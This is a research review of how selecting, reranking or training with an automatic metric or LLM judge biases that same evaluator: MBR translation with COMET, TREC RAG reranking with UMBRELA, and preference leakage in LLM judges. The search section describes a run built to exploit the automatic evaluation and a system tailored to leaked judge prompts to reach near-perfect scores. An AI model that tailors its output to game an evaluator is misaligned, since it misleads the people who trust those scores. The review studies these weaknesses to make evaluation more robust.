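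All of these results rely on chrF, a crude metric that penalises a good translation for wording things differently from the reference. Pombal and colleagues concede that such formulas may be biased against MBR output, so they also looked at human scores from WMT24 for English to Chinese. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which used COMET in decoding, and separately GPT-4, against four systems that had not used COMET. COMET's scores for Tower showed the same distortion relative to the human scores. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because Tower and GPT-4 differ in much more than decoding.

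Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran a more tightly controlled test with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per passage from one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and used different metrics to select among them. Raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater scored every version of a passage. Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX from Chinese to English, even though other trained metrics had rated the same outputs significantly better than the greedy ones.

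In one of their examples, a buyer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese source text gives the seller's reply that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET selected a fluent translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy, yet both metrics scored it above the accurate translation from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest this happens because a metric like MetricX compares candidates only with each other during MBR, never with the source text, so a fluent mistake that recurs across the pool looks like consensus.

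### MINTADJUST

If the inflation appears as a COMET score too high for a translation's other scores, a model of the normal relationship might remove it. MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, works this way and needs no human ratings:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET. In the main test these were Tower's own greedy translations of the WMT24 texts.
2. Score each one with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
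3. For each language pair, train a random forest (an average of many small decision trees, here 1,000) to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. For every translation by every contest system, feed the four scores to the forest and use its prediction in place of the real COMET score. Average the predictions to rank the systems.

A translation that COMET alone overrates should then get roughly the COMET score that its other scores would normally imply.

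The test of the correction covered every pair of WMT24 systems that included Tower with MBR. It used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence that one system is better under the metric's scores with the same confidence under the annotators' scores. For each pair it is 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|, where each p is the p-value from a test of whether the first system is better. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a metric that favors neither system gets at least 0.5.

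| Ranking method | All pairs with Tower | Pairs with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank, without COMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

MINTADJUST comes first in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is only 0.0001 over all pairs and 0.007 among the strongest systems. Pombal and colleagues add in the published version that it also did better than MetaMetrics-MT (0.8080 and 0.6506), which combines the same metrics but is trained on human ratings. The more striking result is that switching to MetricX or XCOMET ranked Tower no more accurately than the metric Tower had used to choose its outputs.

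A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. But it was the best of 18 configurations on the same test data, so part of its lead is probably luck.

MINTADJUST was the best or joint best metric for five of the 11 language pairs. For English to Ukrainian it was clearly worse than uncorrected COMET, scoring 0.715 against 0.814. For English to Japanese, against the three strong rivals, it improved on COMET only from 0.301 to 0.316, well below what a metric that rated every system equally would get, while chrF scored 0.699. Results for Japanese to Chinese were similar. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge the likely cause, which is that three of the four inputs are trained metrics related to COMET, and COMET decoding inflates them as well. When they are all wrong in the same direction, the forest predicts a high COMET score and the correction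 fails to remove the error. The method also requires knowing which metric a system used, which contest organisers learn only if the team tells them.

### Real gains from choosing and tuning with metrics

Selecting translations by metric can still be useful. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to generate up to 1,024 translations of each text, then used CometKiwi to select one. They excluded CometKiwi from the evaluation and used six other metrics. Two of these, COMET and XCOMET, are closely related to CometKiwi, so the evaluation was not fully independent of it. But they also had four bilingual annotators score 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model, from 0 to 100.

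| Model size | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 |

Every model improved, and each one with selection outscored the next larger model without it. The human reference translation scored 73.49. BLEU and chrF++ did not reflect much of the improvement. Scores on both peaked at 16 to 32 candidates, then declined slightly, and no smaller model outscored a larger one on either metric. A fall in chrF under MBR is therefore poor evidence by itself that the translations got worse.

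The result conflicts less with that of Kovacs and colleagues than it seems to. Kovacs and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, whereas Tan and colleagues started from a single random sample, which is often worse than the greedy translation. Part of Tan and colleagues' gain probably comes from discarding bad samples. They also used weaker models, which had more room to improve. Their 7B model gained 22.8 points, and their 72B model gained 5.2.

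Selection made translations from English to Icelandic worse. The Qwen models handle Icelandic badly, and their candidates drifted into other languages, which CometKiwi scored highly. For one sentence, the first candidate was broken Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi, while the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. Scores on every trained metric, including those outside the COMET family, kept rising with the number of candidates. Only BLEU and chrF++ scores fell, and they did so for every model except the largest. In the 2026 contest, CometKiwi and MetricX similarly selected Russian text when the target language was Kazakh.

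Selecting translations with several metrics at once leaves fewer errors that can be exploited. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates under each of several trained metrics and overlap formulas, then chose the one with the best average rank. Raters scored these choices significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and best of all the methods in five of the six language pairs. In the unshipped-order example, CometKiwi and COMET gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, so it was not chosen under the combined ranking.

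Training on a metric can also bring gains that people confirm. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes using MetricX to pick the best of 128 Gemini translations as training data, and then as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. TranslateGemma was the model that MetricX rated highest in the 2026 contest experiment. Its 27B version improved on the original Gemma 3's MetricX scores in all 55 language pairs tested. COMET, which was not among the rewards, also rose, from 83.1 to 84.4.

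Professional translators then compared the two models in ten language pairs, on different texts, using an error score where lower is better. TranslateGemma scored better in seven pairs, for example 3.1 against 4.7 for English to Marathi. The two models were level in both pairs that translate into German. TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese to English, at 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. For English to German, the MetricX score had improved by about 27%, from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' error score was 2.2 before tuning and 2.3 after.

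## Search systems reranked and scored by the same language model

In search, a reranker and an automatic judge both predict which documents are relevant to a query. The reranker moves those documents to the top, while the judge uses its predictions to score the ranking. In 2024 the organisers of a search contest concluded that a language-model judge could replace human assessors. Two critics responded by using that judge's labels to rerank the contestants' results.

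### Pools, relevance labels and two scores

The contest was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Each team runs its system on the same queries and submits a ranked list of results for each query, and the full set of lists is called a run. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents, used a collection of 113.5 million passages.

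Nobody can label that many passages, so TREC uses pooling, which NIST's *TREC Lingo* defines as taking the top n documents from each run. If one system's top two passages are A and B and another's are B and C, assessors label A, B and C. Passage D, which neither system ranked in its top two, gets no label, and scoring usually counts it as irrelevant. The 2024 pools took the top 20 passages from each run. Assessors used labels from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer).

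NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, turns the labels into a score. It adds up the grades of the returned passages, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order. With g₁ as the grade of the first passage, a common form is

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

NDCG = DCG of the system's order / DCG of the ideal order.

Suppose there are only three passages, with grades 3, 2 and 0, and a system returns them in the order 2, 0, 3. Its DCG is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The ideal order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so the NDCG is 3.5 / 4.26 = 0.82. NDCG@20 counts only the first 20 positions.

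The translation contests measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

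### The case for automatic labels

The judge, UMBRELA, is an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft's Bing has used since late 2022. It gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and prompts it to grade the passage from 0 to 3, considering the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA on 77 runs from 19 teams. UMBRELA labelled the pools for all 301 queries, and NIST's assessors labelled 27 of them without its help. On those 27 queries, the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's labels and the ranking based on the assessors' labels had a tau of 0.890 by NDCG@20 and 0.944 by NDCG@100. The organisers took the queries from recent Bing logs shortly before the contest, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

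UMBRELA graded more leniently than the human assessors, giving a 0 to an average of 108 of the 332 passages in each pool, compared with the assessors' 172. The difference hardly affected the ranking of the runs. Agreement was much lower on single queries, where tau for NDCG@20 averaged 0.553, but many of the disagreements cancelled out over 27 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for ranking whole runs.

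### Reranking every run with the scoring labels

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to rerank its results. They sorted the passages in each submitted run by the grades UMBRELA had given them in the contest, keeping the original order among ties. They then scored the reranked runs twice, once with the same UMBRELA grades and once with the human labels.

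The reranked runs consistently improved under the human labels, so UMBRELA is a useful reranker. But its own labels greatly overstated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. General leniency probably doesn't explain all of this gap. Among the original runs, one system that Clarke and Dietz single out as an outlier scored 0.81 with UMBRELA and 0.63 with assessors, a difference of 0.18. After reranking, the twelve systems above 0.95 each had a difference of more than 0.23.

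The near-perfect scores follow from how NDCG works. A run sorted by the scoring labels already has its passages in the ideal order, so it loses points only for highly graded passages it failed to retrieve. UMBRELA's ranking of the reranked runs therefore mostly reflects how many of these passages each system had found.

Agreement with the human ranking also fell. The fair comparison leaves out the 15 weakest of the 75 systems both before and after reranking, because very weak systems are easy to rank and raise tau.

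| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original runs | Tau with human ranking, reranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best 60 systems, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the best 20, most of the disagreement existed before any reranking, and tau fell by only 0.07. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 for the best five reranked systems, but this is based on only ten pairs, three ranked in the same order and seven in opposite orders.

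Bias towards what UMBRELA rates highly may not explain the whole drop in tau. Sorting every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike, and systems of nearly equal quality are hard to rank with only 27 queries. The inflated scores are therefore clearer evidence of a home-field advantage than the lower tau.

### Two submitted runs that used a judge

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had already entered two runs that used a language model in this way, and had built one of them, uwc1, to exploit the automatic evaluation. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them with a different prompt from UMBRELA's. GPT-4o then compared the top-graded passages in pairs, and these preferences largely determined the final order. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the assessors'. The team gained this advantage without the official grades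 or prompt, though they used the same underlying model.

For uwc2, the team reranked the organisers' baseline run using another relevance prompt. The baseline had ranked seventh by UMBRELA's labels and ninth by the assessors', and the reranked version ranked third and fourth, respectively. The assessors' labels confirmed the improvement, so reranking with a language model does not always produce a large advantage under a language-model judge.

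### Why high agreement did not carry over

A judge can rank systems well even when many of its labels are wrong. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, gave UMBRELA's prompt to FLAN-T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters. On data from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, the model's grades agreed with the assessors' only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet its ranking of 35 systems had a tau of 0.868 with the human ranking.

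This works when the errors affect all systems about equally, because they then largely cancel out in a comparison. Few of the runs submitted in 2024 contained anything like UMBRELA, so its errors had no strong link to particular systems. Reranking with UMBRELA creates that link by moving the passages it overrates to the top of the list, where NDCG gives them the most weight. The errors then add up, as they do when the same metric is used to select and score translations. The high tau reported by Upadhyay and colleagues is compatible with the inflated scores reported by Clarke and Dietz, because agreement measured on systems that don't use a judge doesn't predict agreement once they do.

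Researchers still validate new judges on systems that don't use them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested a model called Jev as both judge and reranker. As a judge, Jev reproduced the reference rankings of 15 and 16 systems with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93, but none of those systems used Jev. The paper tested Jev's reranking separately, against labels from other sources. In TREC Auto-Judge, a project for comparing automatic judges, participants rank systems already submitted to other TREC tracks, although the project also aims to find the judges' vulnerabilities.

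### Do rerankers favour their own rankings?

Balog and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges and rerankers built on the same model. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, reranked the top 100 results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, for queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Some of the rerankers asked a language model which of two passages was more relevant. Gemini models then graded the results with a version of UMBRELA's prompt. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores for 2020:

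| How the passages were ordered | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, FLAN-UL2 | 0.718 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Pairwise, FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.712 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Pairwise, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.699 | 0.937 | 0.933 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.871 | 0.828 | 0.824 |

The Gemini reranker came third among the language-model rerankers when scored with human labels, but first when scored by either Gemini judge. On the 2019 queries it also came first with human labels, but its lead over the FLAN-UL2 reranker grew from 0.013 with those labels to 0.047 with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini reranker was significantly better than the FLAN-UL2 one in both years, but with human labels the difference was not significant in either year.

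Balog and colleagues put more weight on the last row of the table. The judges scored every language-model reranker above a ranking sorted by the human labels, which Balog and colleagues take as clear evidence of bias towards such rerankers. But that ranking has its own home-field advantage, because the human labels both produced and scored it. The reversal shows that the Gemini judges and the assessors disagree about which passages are best, but not how much of the disagreement is the judges' error.

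The preference does not seem to come from writing style. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher than the originals.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight existing rerankers into judges by converting their outputs into verdicts of relevant or not relevant. The rerankers came from three families, monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1. The judges' rankings of runs submitted to five years of TREC agreed well with the human rankings, with a tau of 0.78 to 0.94 on a score that rewards placing relevant documents early. When the judges scored BM25 and all eight rerankers, each tended to put its own reranker first and others from the same family next. For example, the RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the RankLLaMA-13B judge reversed that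 order.

A judge almost automatically places the reranker that uses the same model first. All the rerankers sorted the same 1,000 BM25 results for each query, and a reranker that sorts by its own relevance score puts every document it would call relevant above the rest, so no other order can score higher with that judge. The judge's preference for rerankers from its own model family is more informative, because a different model produced those rankings.

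The monoT5 judges also rated the Rank1 rerankers far below the RankLLaMA rerankers, and the RankLLaMA judges rated them far below the monoT5 rerankers. Rank1's scores were sometimes close to those of plain BM25. Human labels put Rank1 lower as well, but the assessors had labelled only 71% to 88% of its top ten documents, compared with at least 96% for RankLLaMA. Human labels from an old pool can therefore underrate a new system that finds different documents, which makes them less useful as an independent check.

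### How close real teams come to the simulation

The simulation is more extreme than an ordinary contest because every team reranks with the exact grades that will decide its score. A team in 2024 could have come close to doing this, since UMBRELA's code and GPT-4o were available. Grading 100 passages for each of 301 queries takes about 30,000 calls to the model. The organisers have since published the exact grades, as announced in the TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released*, so anyone who reuses the test collection can now obtain them.

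Many of the best systems in the next year's contest used language models to retrieve or rerank, but the same ten runs led under both human and automatic labels, with the same two at the top. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 46 runs on 22 queries. The automatic labels came from an UMBRELA-style prompt given to several models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. The automatic scores for the top ten runs were all close to the human ones, though 11 of the 45 pairs changed order, a tau of 0.51. Several of these runs had nearly identical human scores, so some changes were likely even without bias.

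By 2026 at least one team had built UMBRELA into its system. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale entry whose initial ranking score gave half its weight to UMBRELA grades from Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B. GPT-5.6-sol then reranked the top 30 documents under a prompt that called it a "strict TREC UMBRELA listwise reranker". The team tested the reranking on 22 earlier queries with three automatic judges. NDCG@10 rose from 0.574 to 0.627 with GPT-5.5 as the judge and from 0.712 to 0.722 with Ministral, but fell from 0.635 to 0.620 with Qwen.

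The largest gain came from a judge in the reranker's own family. The drop when Qwen was the judge also fits a home-field advantage, since Qwen's grades had the most weight in the ranking that GPT-5.6-sol reordered. This test had no human labels, so it can't show whether the reranking helped.

For the contest itself, Irankhah and colleagues kept a document only if Qwen or Ministral gave it an UMBRELA grade of at least 2. The official evaluation applied the same cut-off to its own UMBRELA grades, yet only 45.5% of the submitted documents counted as relevant. Some of the others may not have counted because they had no official grade. Even so, a team that copies the judge's prompt without matching its model may score much lower than the near-perfect results in the simulation.

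Teams that know more about how they will be evaluated can score higher. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a RAG system called Crucible to tailor its answers to a language-model judge. Crucible reached near-perfect scores when the judge's prompts, or the list of facts the judge checked for, leaked or were predictable. They recommend keeping such details hidden from teams and using more than one evaluation method.

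## Chat models trained on answers written by their judge

A judge can shape a chat model without scoring any of its outputs during training. Developers often have a strong language model write answers for a smaller model to imitate, then use the same strong model to judge the smaller one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the bias this can produce in *Preference Leakage*. The smaller model picks up features of the strong model's writing, such as style and format, and the strong model overrates those features when judging.

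### Three models that teach and judge

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B as both teachers and judges. They had all three answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained students to reproduce one teacher's answers (supervised fine-tuning). The students were the pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, because the chat versions might already have learned from some other model's answers. This produced three versions of each student that differed only in which teacher had written their training answers.

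The versions then competed in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions, with a correction for judges' bias towards long answers). In both, a judge picks the better of two answers to each question, and a model's score is its win rate. Arena-Hard also allows ties. The judge is usually a GPT-4 model, and both leaderboards include models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on GPT models' answers. Arena-Hard's rankings have a 96.7% correlation with a leaderboard of human votes on hard prompts. But as with the search contest's judge, high agreement across many systems doesn't rule out bias towards a few of them.

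Li and colleagues had all three models judge every pair of students, which makes this a crossed design.

### The preference leakage score

The score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two teachers involved. For students A and B,

score = ½ × [(own A − average A) / average A + (own B − average B) / average B],

where "own A" is A's win rate when A's teacher judges, and "average A" is the mean of A's win rates under A's teacher and B's teacher.

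Take the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%, an average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, an average of 54.05%. The score is therefore

½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] = ½ × (0.199 + 0.169) = 18.4%.

Changing the judge from Gemini to GPT-4o moves the win rate of GPT-4o's student by 18.3 percentage points, enough to change the winner. The score and this swing are nearly equal when there are no ties and both students' win rates average close to 50%. Otherwise they can differ a lot, because the score divides by the win rate and ties lower win rates. The table gives both figures, with the swings calculated from the win rates in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, counting a tie as half a win.

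| Student and pair of teachers | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard swing (points) | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 17.6 | 18.4% | 18.3 |
| Mistral, GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Mistral, LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 4.7 | 19.8% | 16.9 |
| Qwen, GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 25.6 | 18.6% | 18.5 |
| Qwen, GPT-4o and LLaMA | 1.0% | 7.3 | 2.3% | 2.2 |
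| Qwen, LLaMA and Gemini | 25.4% | 15.9 | 18.4% | 16.7 |

Li and colleagues find that scores are generally higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval and suggest that Arena-Hard's harder questions may be the reason. Much of the difference comes from ties. For the first pair in the table, the Arena-Hard score is 1.5 times the AlpacaEval score, but the swing is slightly smaller.

The score can also be small when the two judges' win rates differ widely. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o gave its Qwen student 57.4% of the wins against LLaMA's student, while LLaMA gave it 39.0%. But GPT-4o called fewer ties, so it also gave LLaMA's student more wins than LLaMA did (13.0% against 9.2%). The two differences nearly cancel in relative terms, so the score is 1.0%.

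Scores are high for the pairs that include Gemini and near zero for GPT-4o with LLaMA. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. Its average scores were 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, but with LLaMA they were −3.5% for Mistral and 0.9% for Qwen. LLaMA therefore shows leakage only when paired with Gemini, and Gemini's own bias could account for most of it.

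The large scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Resampling the Arena-Hard questions left the scores for both Gemini pairs significantly above zero. But the scores depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the prompt raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score for Mistral from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. A repeat in Chinese with a different student, Qwen-3-8B, averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

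### Relation, training method and share of synthetic data

In practice, the judge is often a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of relationship, using Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
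| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a second Mistral model was trained on answers from a model that had learned from the judge's answers. The judge's preferences remained almost unchanged after this extra step, even when the second round used different prompts. A developer could therefore train on an open model's answers and judge with GPT-4o without knowing that the open model had learned from GPT-4o.

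In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which small judge models learn to evaluate from a stronger model's verdicts and come to prefer that model's answers.

For the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the last row, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These are less closely related to the teacher models, but they are also weaker, and partly random verdicts push win rates towards 50% and lower the score. The drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may therefore overstate how quickly shared preferences fade between model generations.

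The training method matters more than the relation. Supervised fine-tuning gave the average of 23.6%, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave an average of 5.2%. In the DPO experiment, the student first learned from human-written answers, then wrote two answers to each new prompt, and the teacher only picked the better one, so the student was never trained on the teacher's own prose. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%. The DPO result does not show that learning from a judge's verdicts is safe in general, because the experiment used a single round of choices between the student's own answers, which is far milder than reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward.

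Diluting the teacher's answers reduced the leakage but did not remove it. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and had one teacher write 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them, while people or a mixture of other models wrote the rest. The score rose with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

Smaller students tend to show more home-field advantage. The average score fell from 26.8% for LLaMA-3-1B to 23.4% for the 8B version, and from 31.8% for Qwen-3-0.6B to 25.6% for the 14B version. Qwen-2.5 is less regular, peaking at 35.4% for the 3B version. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the features that recur in every training answer, such as formatting. They had first concluded that larger students show more of the advantage, after comparing Mistral-7B with Qwen-2.5-14B.

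### What the judge responds to

Judges do not seem able to identify their students' answers. Asked whether a single answer came from its student, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, LLaMA 41.8% and Gemini 53.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. When shown two answers and asked which was its student's, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and LLaMA 29.8%. Li and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to classify answers by student, and it told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% by chance. The students' answers therefore contain clear traces of their teachers. A judge can react to such traces without being able to identify the text's source, so asking it whether it recognises a text is a poor test for leakage.

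To find out which marks matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers so as to neutralise one feature at a time. (Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available, as a judge.)

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
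| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Neutralising style halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini but cut the score for LLaMA and Gemini by less than a quarter. Part of the reduction may come from the rewriting itself, since passing all answers through one model makes them more alike, regardless of which feature the model is told to remove.

Leakage also varies with the kind of question. The score was lowest for mathematics, at 7.7%, between 16% and 21% for business, daily life, science and writing, and highest for programming, at 31.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is greatest on subjective questions, and they count programming as subjective because a task can have many acceptable solutions. That classification is doubtful, since running a program can show whether it works. But the judges only read the code, and a judge's preferences influence its verdict more when it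 doesn't verify that an answer works. Scores varied little with the criteria that judges cited in their explanations, from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness.

### Judges that prefer their own text or their own family

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards text by another model that learned from the judge. Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own text, has been studied for longer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When further training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better or worse at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose or fell accordingly. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that models prefer their text because they recognise it.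 Li and colleagues' judges preferred text they could not recognise, so preference leakage, at least, does not require recognition.

Much of the early evidence for self-preference has since weakened. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be biased, or it may be unable to solve the question and just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how much the vote changed. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. In a rerun of the news-summary test, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time on one dataset, but for other models' inferior summaries 17.8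 points more often. Some bias remained after this control, particularly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

More recent models still show self-preference when researchers compare how different judges rank the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was about half as large for simulated patient consultations. Labelling each answer with its author slightly reduced the bias.

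Judges also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models in a design where no judge saw its own text. It compared how different judges rated the same family, and found that all four families got a lift from their own judge, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human verdicts left the effect unchanged. Comparing how one judge rates its own family and others would be misleading, because a strong family deserves to win. By that measure Qwen, the strongest, looked heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, looked neutral. The lift averaged 6.7 points, about six times the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking.

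Familiarity seems to explain part of this lift. Judges gave each token in text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text, and controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. Leakage could work the same way, since training a student on a judge's answers should make the student's text more predictable to that judge. Awuni and colleagues did not test any such students.

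Shared-family bias isn't universal. *CAREBench* (2026) reports only modest leniency by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 towards their own families when judging responses to child-safety prompts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no family preference for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models.

### Could the judge's student really be better?

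If GPT-4o scores precise answers higher, Gemini scores thorough ones higher, and each student learns its own judge's strength, then each judge would prefer its own student for a good reason, and the leakage score would still be high. The crossed design cancels only the quality differences that both judges detect. It can't distinguish a legitimate difference in standards from a worthless habit that judge and student share, such as favoring certain headings.

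Human judgements partly answer this question. Three annotators compared the Mistral students on 100 AlpacaEval questions, and Li and colleagues took the majority verdict. The table shows the share of wins each evaluator gave the first student in the pair.

| Students compared | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
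| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

In the first row, which compares Gemini's student with GPT-4o's, the human figure lies between those of the two teachers, as expected if each overrates its own student. Gemini gave its student 12.8 points more than the humans did, and GPT-4o gave its student 5.4 more. LLaMA, which had taught neither, came closest to the human result. In comparisons with LLaMA's student, Gemini overrated its own student by 18.9 points, and GPT-4o overrated its own by 5.8. LLaMA underrated its own student by 10.1 points against GPT-4o's and overrated it slightly against Gemini's.

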